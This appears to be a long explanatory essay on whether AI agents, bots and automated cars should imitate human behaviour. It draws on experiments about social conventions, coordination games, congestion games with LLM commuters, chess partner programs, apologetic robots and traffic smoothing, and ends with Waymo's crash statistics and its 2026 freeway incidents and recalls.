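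The share of committed members needed to overturn a convention varies much more in groups of AI agents. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which convention the group held, since a letter that the model favoured was harder to dislodge. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven of the small models. Two tipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, so none fell between the 21% that failed and the 25% that succeeded with people. An engineer who used agents to predict how readily people would adopt a new convention could greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

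How easily committed agents can change a group's convention depends on their position in its network as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that could interact only with their neighbours in a network. In the network with the most uneven connections, the share of committed agents needed to change the convention was typically 16% when they were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest connections, and 3% when they had the most. The simulation included no people, but if people respond similarly, one AI assistant that talks to everybody in an organisation could change its conventions more easily than a much larger number of agents that each deal with a few colleagues.

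An agent that follows one rule every time acts as a committed member, whatever its designer intended. But the known tipping points come from groups made up entirely of people or entirely of agents. The closest to a mixed test is Chen and colleagues' group, in which eight stubborn agents made up a third of the members. That is well over 25%, yet the group did not unite around the agents' descriptions. The task differed from those in the tipping-point experiments in important ways, because the group had no convention to overturn and could describe the figure in endless ways. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a quarter of a mixed population can bring the rest over to its convention.

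### When people keep what a machine found

Unfamiliar behaviour from machines can also leave people better off. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people play a game in which each move along a network wins or loses points. Most people avoid losses, which limited them to 2,000 points in ten moves. The best strategy accepts three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400, for a total of up to 2,650.

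The researchers arranged the players in 30 chains, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, and watched and copied that player's moves. In 15 chains, all the players were people. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had learned the game by trial and error. A program could practise on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while a person got through six in that time.

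Only one of the 600 people in the all-human chains discovered the best strategy. People learned it in all 15 chains that began with machines, and in nine of those they kept it until the last generation, long after the machines had gone. They applied it to networks they had never seen, and between 30% and 50% of the players in each later generation described it in their own words. In the last generation, people in these chains earned about 230 points more per network than people in the all-human ones.

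A program trained to copy people would almost never have shown them this strategy, so the experiment is good evidence that designers can lose something by making machines imitate human play. But the strategy is not a convention, because it benefits whoever uses it, whatever the other players do. The first person to adopt it gains at once, while the first person to try B in the opening model would get nothing. People in the experiment also saw the scores before they chose whom to learn from, and 87% picked the highest scorer. People in a conversation or on a road have no such scores to show them whose habits work best.

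Even under these favourable conditions, six of the 15 chains lost the strategy again. In the researchers' simulations, strategies that were hard to pass on died out, and did so faster when learners could not easily tell who was doing well. Earlier pilot experiments had shown that the range of strategies people can usefully learn from machines can be narrow. People found the simpler strategies without help, and they could not learn the ones that needed a long and exact series of moves.

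## Is human inconsistency worth copying?

The programs in that game helped people by consistently doing something that people rarely do. Whether an agent should copy people's inconsistency depends on the kind. One person's behaviour varies randomly, so a driver may pull into a gap today that she would have left yesterday. People also differ from one another, and her neighbour may take such gaps every time. They make systematic mistakes, as most drivers may when judging the speed of an approaching motorcycle. They also admit mistakes visibly, for example by raising a hand to apologise after cutting someone off. An agent can have any of these traits without the others.

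### Random variation

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether simple programs, or bots, could help people coordinate by sometimes acting at random. They placed people in networks of 20 and let each choose green, orange or purple. The group had five minutes to make sure nobody had the same colour as a neighbour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, could change their own at any time, and earned more the sooner the group finished.

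Groups like this can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) gives an example with six players and two colours. Two of the players, Ann and Bob, are neighbours, and each also has two other neighbours who are connected to nobody else. Suppose Ann and Bob are both red and the other four are blue. Ann clashes with Bob, but if she turned blue she would clash with two players instead of one, so she stays red. Bob stays red for the same reason. The other four have no clashes, so they have no reason to change colour.

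Suppose Ann turns blue at random. If one of her two outer neighbours reacts before she reconsiders, that neighbour turns red, and blue becomes the better colour for Ann. Her other outer neighbour then turns red too, which solves the problem. Ann's error briefly made things worse, but the group needed a move like it to reach the solution. When all six players always minimise their own clashes, they get stuck from 29 of 120 random starts, or 24%. If each player has a 30% chance of being someone who sometimes picks at random, the figure falls to about 24% × 0.7⁶, or 3%, because any one such player can free the group.

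In the experiment with people, all-human groups solved 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. In other games, three bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Groups whose three best-connected positions were held by bots that chose at random 10% of the time solved 17 of 20 networks, with a median time of 103 seconds. These bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions.

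Too much noise stops a group from settling. A random pick changes a bot's colour two times in three, so with 30% noise, at least one of the three bots changes colour for no good reason in about half of all turns. With 10% noise, this falls to fewer than one turn in five. Shirado and Christakis found that the noisier bots, when placed centrally, shortened the deadlocks but created more clashes overall, and even people far from them began to play more erratically. When the central bots had no noise, there were fewer clashes but the deadlocks lasted longer, partly because the people playing with these bots became less likely to try a colour that looked wrong.

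The bots' position mattered because a bot with few neighbours can disturb only a small part of the network. No level of noise made a significant difference when the bots were at the edges.

The evidence for this result is weaker than the halved time suggests. The researchers tried nine combinations of noise and position, and only one differed significantly from the all-human groups (p = 0.015). If none of the nine had an effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in eight. However, an overall test found differences among the groups. In a further experiment, 340 people who knew they were playing with bots took about as long as those who had not known, which makes a fluke less likely.

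Direct replications with people are hard to find. In simulations, Jones, Pauls and Fu found that the right amount of noise depends heavily on the network. Where agents had about 20 neighbours each, random choices mostly hindered them. Where they had about two, a little noise spread over many agents worked best in networks of 50, but no level worked well in networks of 500. They also tried agents that randomise only when they have a clash they cannot fix. These agents leave settled parts of the network alone, but more of them are needed. In the six-player example, only Ann or Bob could then break the deadlock. Gächter, an economist who wrote a commentary on the original experiment, suggested working out how much noise to add, and where, for each kind of network.

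A later experiment by the original team, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), again found that simple bots could help people, but these bots helped by changing who was connected to whom. This result supports using simple bots in general more than it supports using noise.

Human inconsistency can bring some of the same benefit as the bots' noise. In the all-human groups, networks were more likely to be solved when well-connected players sometimes chose a colour that increased clashes. But the bots made random choices at a fixed rate set by their designers, rather than copying how people vary. Shirado and Christakis also worked out a full solution in advance and gave three central positions fixed colours from it. This worked about as well as the noisy bots. An agent that knows a good solution can therefore be perfectly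 consistent, and noise is most useful when nobody knows one.

Bots modelled on people have done less well, though the evidence is thin. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Takko, Monsivais and colleagues (2021) fitted bots to choices people had made in an earlier cooperative game. Players swapped places in a network to gather their colour into one cluster. Groups of 30 people earned the maximum points in every game, but groups that were half bots did worse. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) cites this experiment in arguing that simple noisy bots may help more than bots that superficially imitate people.

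However, the bots were pursuing a different goal from the people. They came from a game in which everyone wanted complete clusters of ten, while the people now earned points when a cluster reached six and again at nine. The bots kept moving and broke up clusters that people wanted to keep. This is a good reason to check that the goals match before transferring human behaviour from one task to another, but it is weak evidence about the value of human variation.

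In Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*, Christakis compared useful noise to mutation. If every member of a species were perfectly adapted, he said, the species would die out when its environment changed. But mutation helps by making individuals differ from one another, and members of a group can differ without any of them acting at random.

### Differences between agents

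Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied what happens when those differences are missing. In their game, N commuters choose each morning between two identical roads. If n of them take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and if they all choose the same road, everyone takes 100. When a share p of the commuters takes one road, the group's average is

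60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes

The average therefore rises with any uneven split, whether the crowd stays on one road or swings between the two.

The commuters were 50 agents running on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning turned off. Each agent knew the rules, along with the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days. The researchers instructed each agent to consider how the others might react to the same information. They ran each version ten times, for 60 rounds, and the versions differed only in the daily traffic report.

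| Daily report | What the agents did | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost all changed road every day | 96 |
| Yesterday's time on each road | Swung between the roads, but less widely | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded | Stayed fairly balanced | 64 |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | About 96% stayed on the other road | 95 |
| Coin tosses, for comparison | | 60.8 |

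Adding one sentence, a warning about a rush to the emptier road, raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes. The agents avoided that road, so the rush never came. If 47 of the 50 agents take one road, their trip lasts 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. Any one of them could switch to the other road, where it would be the fourth agent, and need only 26.4 minutes. Yet when Ezaki and colleagues extended the ten runs to 100 rounds, every group stayed in this lopsided split.

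Each of these agents was very easy to predict. In a version with 20 commuters, 98 of 100 agents took the less crowded road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds. They switched roads after only about 3% of slow days, and the few that reached the emptier road usually went back the next morning. The groups did badly because all the agents were predictable in the same way. A designer who tested one agent would see a commuter with a plausible reason for avoiding a road that might fill up.

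People handled the same warning well. Six groups of 20 that received it averaged 61.8 minutes, and six that received the previous day's times instead averaged 62.0. Groups of 20 people tossing coins would get the same result, but these people were not choosing at random. Among those who received the warning, how often someone took the less crowded road in the first half of the game strongly predicted how often they did in the second (a correlation of 0.81). They took it 51% of the time on average, but some nearly always took it and others nearly always avoided it. The groups may have stayed balanced because their members had different but fairly consistent habits, though the experiment did not isolate that cause.

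Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in 24 groups of 20 and gave every group the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| Agents in the group | Group average (minutes) | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

With five agents, the people balanced the roads and everyone had much the same journey, but with 15 agents they could not. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, which is close to what happened. The agents still travelled faster than in groups of 20 agents without any people, which had averaged about 96 minutes, because each person who chose the empty road left the other one less crowded. But someone who had sent an agent to choose a road for them would have spent nearly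 twice as long travelling as someone who chose for themselves.

People adapted without knowing much about the group. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63%, 67% and 69% of it, when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. They mostly stayed on a road after a fast day and left it after a slow one, which is enough to find a road that is reliably empty.

Other models showed the same tendency, but often much more weakly. The warning added about three minutes for agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for those on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both already tended to avoid the recommended road, and the warning made them avoid it more, but it also reduced their swings from day to day. Letting agents reason for longer does not reliably keep them from getting stuck on one road. With reasoning turned on, groups of GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning,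 and none became stuck. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, became stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including the five without the warning.

The comparison between people and agents has other weaknesses. The human and agent groups had different incentives and ran at different times, and one alternative wording of the warning lowered the agents' average to 83 minutes. Places filled first in the mixed groups that needed more people, so those who played with 15 agents tended to arrive later and may have differed from the rest. In all eight sets of three, the groups became less balanced as the number of agents rose, but some sets shared recruitment times, so they are not fully independent tests. The gap in travel times with 15 agents is harder to dismiss because it follows almost directly from the agents all choosing the same road.

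The agents needed to vary their choices, but they could have done so without imitating people. If 50 identical agents had each acted on a coin toss made by ordinary software rather than by the language model, they would have averaged 60.8 minutes. In the groups with 15 agents, coin tosses would also have shared the delays more equally, although the people would have lost their empty road. Giving agents different information can also vary their choices. When the researchers gave the warning to only five of 20 agents and yesterday's times to the other 15, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all received the times and 95 when all received the warning. A mixture of models might also help, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test that.

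Randomness of this kind suits choices that other people do not need to predict. Other road users don't mind which of two roads a particular car takes, as long as the cars spread out, but people at a crossing need to know whether it will stop. A company could randomise its cars' routes and still have every car drive the same way.

### Systematic mistakes

Chess provides the clearest evidence on whether an agent should share people's characteristic mistakes. The strongest programs have beaten the best players for two decades, and programmers have long weakened them so that ordinary players can enjoy a game, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether limiting the search makes programs play like people. It used 15 versions of the program Stockfish, each with a different search limit,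 to predict moves from human games. The stronger versions predicted best for players at almost every level, which suggests that the mistakes a weakened program makes are mostly not the ones a weak player would make.

Their own program, Maia, learned only from human games. They trained nine versions on games by players of different strengths, and each version best predicted the moves of players near the level it was trained on. A separate network predicted when someone was about to make a serious mistake. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a later version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard test, compared with 51.6% for the original. A position typically offers more than 30 legal moves.

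Maia also reproduces some known human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia favours captures and checks over quieter moves more strongly than Leela, a very strong program. But *Maia-2* (2024) explains that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, because people try to avoid them and their errors are partly random.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowing about these mistakes makes a program a better partner. In one of the paper's games, each side had a strong player and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which one played it. The weak player was a version of Maia trained on players at about the 20th percentile. A strong program that ignores its partner's weakness may steer the game into a position that requires a brilliant move, which its partner may then have to find.

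The best of their new programs looked two turns ahead and considered who might be moving at each one. Its team won 66.5% of the points against a team led by Leela, although it won only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. By Leela's estimate, the program's own moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.16 points for the opposing Leela's moves. But its weak partner's moves lowered that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the weak player on the other team. Some of this gap came from the program helping its partner, and some from it setting traps for the opposing weak player.

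Predicting a weak partner's moves worked better than imitating them. In another of their games, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with it. A program that searched ahead using Maia's predictions won 60% of the points in this game against a team led by Leela. When Maia made all its team's moves itself, the team won 40%. Similarly, in Hanabi, the best response to a clone did far better with human-like partners than the clone did.

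Knowing one partner's mistakes does not always help with another. Programs built for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish as strong as Maia, which makes different kinds of mistakes. They did better with models of 23 individual players. The two-turn program won significantly more than half the points with 18 of them, though its median score was only 53.3%. Hamade and colleagues did not test any of the programs with people, but they report that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura does something similar when naming pieces for a weaker partner. He often passes over the best choice for one that suits the partner better.

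Teaching is the other obvious use. A tutoring program that predicts which errors are typical at a student's level can choose positions where the student is likely to go wrong and recommend a good move that the student will know how to follow up. There is little evidence that students learn more this way. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge in chess programs to teach people.

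None of these uses requires the tutor or partner to make the mistakes itself. Monroe and colleagues trained the same network design on human games to make Maia-3, and on games between programs to make a version of Leela that beat Stockfish in several tournaments. One company could run both and let the strong player use the human model. Human mistakes are worth reproducing when a person wants a realistic opponent to practise against, or when an engineer needs a stand-in for people, like the human proxies in Hanabi.

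### Admitting mistakes

Every agent fails sometimes, so its designer also has to decide how it should behave afterwards. Experiments with deliberately faulty robots show that people can be quite forgiving. In *To Err Is Robot* (Mirnig et al., 2017), people answered a small humanoid robot's questions and built Lego models on its instructions. They liked the robot better when it made errors, though they did not consider it more human-like or more intelligent. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem et al., 2015), people rated a home robot as less reliable and trustworthy when it behaved erratically, but they were nearly as willing to carry out its unusual requests.

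Neither result is a good reason to add faults. An agent can be likeable without being useful, and a person who follows instructions from a robot they consider unreliable may come to harm. When Hanabi players could see that an agent had thrown away a point, they rated it much lower.

*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that varied what a robot said while keeping the number of failures the same. In 51 groups, three people and a humanoid robot each built a section of railway on a tablet, and a round succeeded only if all four finished. The researchers made every player, including the robot, fail twice over 30 rounds. In some groups, the robot made a "vulnerable" remark after each round and apologised when it had caused the failure. In others, it gave neutral facts, such as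 the number of rounds completed, and did not mention its mistakes. In the rest, it said nothing between rounds.

People in the groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. They talked mostly with one another. They also described their groups as more positive and more fun. The robot failed equally often in all the groups, so its errors cannot explain the difference.

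The robot's admissions of error may not explain the whole effect either. It apologised only for its own two failures, and its other vulnerable remarks were personal stories and jokes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the apologies from that of the stories and jokes. The experiment also measured conversation, not how well people played. More talk could help a team solve a problem together, but it could distract people whose work needs concentration.

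Admitting a mistake can also give a partner useful information. A partner who sees an odd move has to work out whether it was a signal, a clever plan or a slip. If the agent says at once that it made a mistake, the partner does not have to guess and will not learn a false lesson about what such moves mean. This only works if the admission is true. Traeger and colleagues' robot told the truth when it said it had caused a round to fail, but it also talked about its football team's unbeaten season in 2014. A designer can have an agent apologize for real mistakes without giving it an invented human past.

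## What happens when automated cars share the road with human drivers?

A little randomness helped people who were stuck on a colouring problem, but on a crowded road, small variations in how people drive can bring traffic to a halt. Motorway traffic often slows to a crawl, speeds up and slows again, even with no accident or closed lane ahead. Traffic engineers call this a stop-and-go wave. An automated car can smooth out these waves by driving more steadily than people do.

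### How one steady car can smooth traffic

Suppose a line of cars is moving at 25 km/h and the first driver briefly slows by 1 km/h. The second driver reacts after the gap has begun to shrink and has to brake a little harder. If every driver slows 10% more than the one in front, the 11th car slows by about 2.6 km/h and the 35th stops. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join at the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road as a wave. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review that covers traffic experiments, attributes these waves to differences in how people drive.

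A car can break this chain by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front alternates between ten seconds at 10 metres per second and ten seconds at 5, while the car behind it holds a steady 7.5. The gap between them grows by 25 metres in the fast phase and shrinks by 25 metres in the slow one, so both cars cover the same distance. The next driver back has no changes in speed to overreact to.

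Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). They told the drivers to follow the car ahead as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. In each of three runs, a stop-and-go wave appeared within three minutes, and the researchers then changed how one car drove.

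In the first run, software held that car at a target speed, chosen by someone watching the track, unless the car in front was too close. It began to slow down when the gap fell below

6 + *v*² metres

where *v* is how fast it was closing on the car in front, in metres per second. At equal speeds it allowed a gap of 6 metres, but if it was closing at 3 metres per second it began to slow at 15. In the second run, a trained human driver aimed for a target speed in much the same way. In the third, a different program set its own target by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, which was about one lap.

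The table compares traffic during the wave with the best period under control. The first three measures cover all the cars on the track.

| Who controlled the steady car | Variation in speed | Fuel used | Hard braking (times per car per km) | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a target from outside | −81% | −43% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14% |
| Trained human driver | −50% | −22% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +10% |
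| Software with its own target | −55% | −28% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −2.5% |

One car in 21 is less than 5% of the traffic, so a small number of automated cars could make a noticeable difference. The reductions in fuel use and braking are more convincing than the improvement in flow. Flow fell slightly in the third run, and in the first run it was highest after the researchers switched the software off, even though the wave was coming back. The target speed also has to suit the traffic. When the researchers raised it from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, the car kept catching up with the one in front, and the wave returned.

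These were single runs of under ten minutes, and the instruction to close gaps probably made waves more likely. But drivers on real roads close gaps too, and a car that copied them would help create the waves. The human driver's success suggests that the benefit comes from the steady style rather than from automation itself. People rarely drive this way without training, so the style is machine-like for this question. The other drivers didn't have to understand it. They only had to follow the car in front, and Stern and colleagues told them not to try to guess whether the software was on.

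Traffic is harder to smooth on real motorways because they have several lanes. In 2022, researchers drove 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where a monitoring system tracks every vehicle on the road. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, reported that a single automated vehicle in one of the four lanes made the speeds around it more even, over time and from one vehicle to the next. This suggests that the effect also occurs outside closed tracks, but a result for one car does not show how much 100 cars achieve together.

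On a road with several lanes, a driver who sees a large gap may also pull into it. Nobody could do this on the circular track, but Stern and colleagues expected it on wider roads. Their second program therefore limited the gap by making the automated car speed up as the gap grew, to 1 metre per second above the car's average speed once the gap reached 30 metres.

The cars on the track had about 12 metres of road each, so a 30-metre gap has room for two more at that spacing. Each car that pulls in takes up space the steady car needs to absorb the next slowdown. To get 12 metres back, the steady car has to drive more slowly than the cars ahead for a while. If one driver cuts in every minute, it must average 0.2 metres per second less than they do, a small difference at 7.5 metres per second. If one cuts in every ten seconds, it must go 1.2 metres per second slower, or about a sixth of its speed.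 Drivers behind may then overtake, and lane changes are a common cause of waves. A steady car may therefore do less good on a road where people change lanes often, and its designers can't work out how much less from single-lane experiments.

### Misread signals at junctions

A driver following a steady car needs little information from it, but at a junction drivers have to work out who will go first, largely by watching how the other cars move. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied this using videos people had posted online of Waymo's cars and of Teslas running the company's self-driving software. The self-driving cars sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when others had given way to them.

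Other road users can see how an automated car moves but not why, and the same movement can have several causes. Suppose the car stops short of a junction because its software can't identify an object at the kerb. A driver on the side road thinks the car is giving way and pulls out, just as the software classifies the object as harmless and the automated car sets off too. Or suppose the automated car creeps forward because a parked van blocks its sensors. The other driver may think it is going first and wait for it, while the automated car is also waiting.

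Videos are good evidence of how these misunderstandings unfold, but not of how often they happen, because people are more likely to post a clip of a car getting stuck than of an uneventful turn. The cars in these videos were also running software that is now several years old.

Waymo has since tried to make its cars less hesitant. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told Bindley in 2025 that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary in traffic as busy as San Francisco's. Pedestrians may find it harder to take advantage of a car that takes its turn promptly, but the car has less time to recover when it misjudges what someone else will do.

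### What passengers and pedestrians like

People inside an automated car judge its driving differently from people outside. Passengers know where the car is going, and they mostly want a smooth ride and some assurance that the car has detected what is around it. Other road users care little about the ride, but they need to know what the car will do next.

*Driving Style* (Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues, 2019), a University of Warwick study, compared how passengers responded to two styles of automated driving. The 43 volunteers rode in small driverless pods. For one group, the pods drove like a careful person, stopping at junctions and edging forward as if to peek round the corner. For the other, they drove into clear junctions without stopping, as if other vehicles and roadside equipment had already signalled that the way was clear. Trust rose in both groups as the rides went on, with no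 statistically significant difference between them. In interviews, passengers described advantages and drawbacks of both styles.

With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest preference, but its results make it unlikely that passengers strongly need a car to act like a person. The results don't cover other drivers, who could interpret the same behaviour quite differently. When a pod makes a stop that reassures its passenger, a driver on the side road may think it is giving way. A designer could avoid this conflict by showing passengers on a screen what the car has detected, and using its movements to signal its intentions to everyone else.

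Pedestrians don't seem to need human-like driving either. Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter (2021) had people watch a simulated car from a pedestrian's position. The car took bends and braked for a crossing in several styles, some meant to look human and others automated. Participants could like a style without seeing it as human.

Liking a style is different from being able to predict it, as the distracted walkers in the corridor experiment showed. To find out whether pedestrians can predict what a car will do, researchers need to measure how early pedestrians correctly judge that it will stop, as well as ask what they think of it.

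The two groups' interests sometimes coincide. In the first run on the circular track, hard braking almost disappeared, which would make the ride more comfortable in the steady car and in the cars behind it. The groups' interests are more likely to conflict at junctions.

### Do people run into automated cars more often?

If an automated car stops where a person would have kept going, the driver behind may run into it. People have long suspected that automated cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. To test this, we need to separate how often these crashes happen, who is to blame and how serious they are.

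Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles driven with no one at the wheel through June 2026. The "expected" figures below are estimates of how many injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
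| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Per mile, Waymo's cars are in about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human-driven cars. Rear-end crashes still make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers, mainly because Waymo's cars are so rarely in other kinds of injury crash.

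The figures do not show which vehicle struck which, but they allow a rough estimate. In ordinary traffic, each two-car rear-end crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit, and the human benchmark counts both. So in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, the car would be the one in front. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes in total. If they were in front in all of them, other drivers hit them about as often as they hit human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars did some of the hitting, other drivers hit them fewer than 88 times.

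These numbers therefore show little sign that people hit Waymos from behind unusually often. The calculation is crude, because some crashes involve more than two cars and chance alone could easily move a count of 88 by 15 or 20. Waymos might also cause some crashes by stopping unexpectedly and prevent others by braking more gently, which could leave the total unchanged.

The airbag figures also suggest that other vehicles usually run into Waymos, rather than the reverse. About 80 of Waymo's crashes set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, but only about 13 set one off in the Waymo. With human drivers, about two thirds of such crashes would set off an airbag in the driver's own car. Front airbags protect people in a car that hits something head first, so we would expect this pattern if other vehicles were running into Waymos. However, these figures cover all types of crash, and a Waymo's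 airbags might also not go off if it braked early.

Fault is harder to establish. Waymo does not publish who was at fault in its crashes because it considers that a legal question. Insurance claims are a partial substitute. The company cites a study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Such large reductions would be surprising if insurers often held Waymo responsible. But even when the driver behind is legally at fault for following too closely, an unexpected stop may have contributed to the crash, so engineers who want to prevent similar crashes should consider the stop as well as legal fault.

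In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported with other vehicles or fixed objects, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch. Companies that run driverless cars have to report even these collisions, while human drivers often don't, so a count of all collisions makes automated cars look worse than they are. But 34 of the rear-end crashes were hard enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, 41% fewer than expected with human drivers.

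The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and the car behind it swerved into a third car, the crash would not count. The human figures also omit such crashes, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a confusing style of driving could cause this kind of crash, and the data would not show it.

### What the overall safety record can and can't settle

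Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected with human drivers, or 841 fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The effect is too large to be due to chance.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, though the reduction was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, one of its four cities. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two studies counted different kinds of crash over different periods, so both could be right.

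We can't tell from this record whether Waymo's driving style prevents crashes, because its cars also differ from human drivers in other ways. They see in all directions, never drink and never look at a phone. An 82% reduction could result if constant attention prevented nine in ten crashes and the driving style caused a few extra, or if attention prevented seven in ten and the driving style prevented more. Pixel Envy's blog post credited the record to caution and deference, but someone who favours human-like driving could reply that the cars got safer as they became more assertive.

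One way to separate these would be to compare Waymo's cars with drivers who are sober and watching the road. Waymo models such drivers in some of its research on avoiding collisions, but it can't calculate their real crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Another way would be to compare the cautious and assertive versions of the software on the same streets. Waymo's published totals pool all versions, partly because smaller groups would give less certain results. Mileage has also grown quickly. Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by March 2026, so roughly 50 million of the 271 million were driven in the following three months. The totals are therefore weighted towards the newer, more assertive driving, but they don't show what difference it made. A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because Waymo also expanded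 into new areas over the same period.

Quartz also reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo partly addresses this by adjusting its figures for human drivers to match the places where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. It also leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have not driven enough miles on them, though the most serious doubts about the cars in 2026 arose from their freeway driving.

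### When people make up new rules

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and had begun to restart them by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*). The company also recalled 3,871 cars. Some had driven onto closed ramps and others into closed lanes on open freeways, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo's recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. A car might not recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding some other hazard.

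The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the documents for a later recall list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the two cases that California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

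On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, and it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. These incidents would not appear in a crash record, which is one reason a regulator may act against a company with an excellent one.

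The incident on Interstate 280 is the clearest example of people improvising a rule. In a "traffic break", Hogan explains, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass while workers clear debris or deal with an accident ahead. Drivers see no sign telling them to stay back, and the posted speed limit still applies. A car that follows the rule "overtake a slow vehicle when the next lane is clear" would try to get past. The first traffic break Hogan met confused him, but he guessed that the officer swerving in front of him wanted him to stay behind, and he slowed down.

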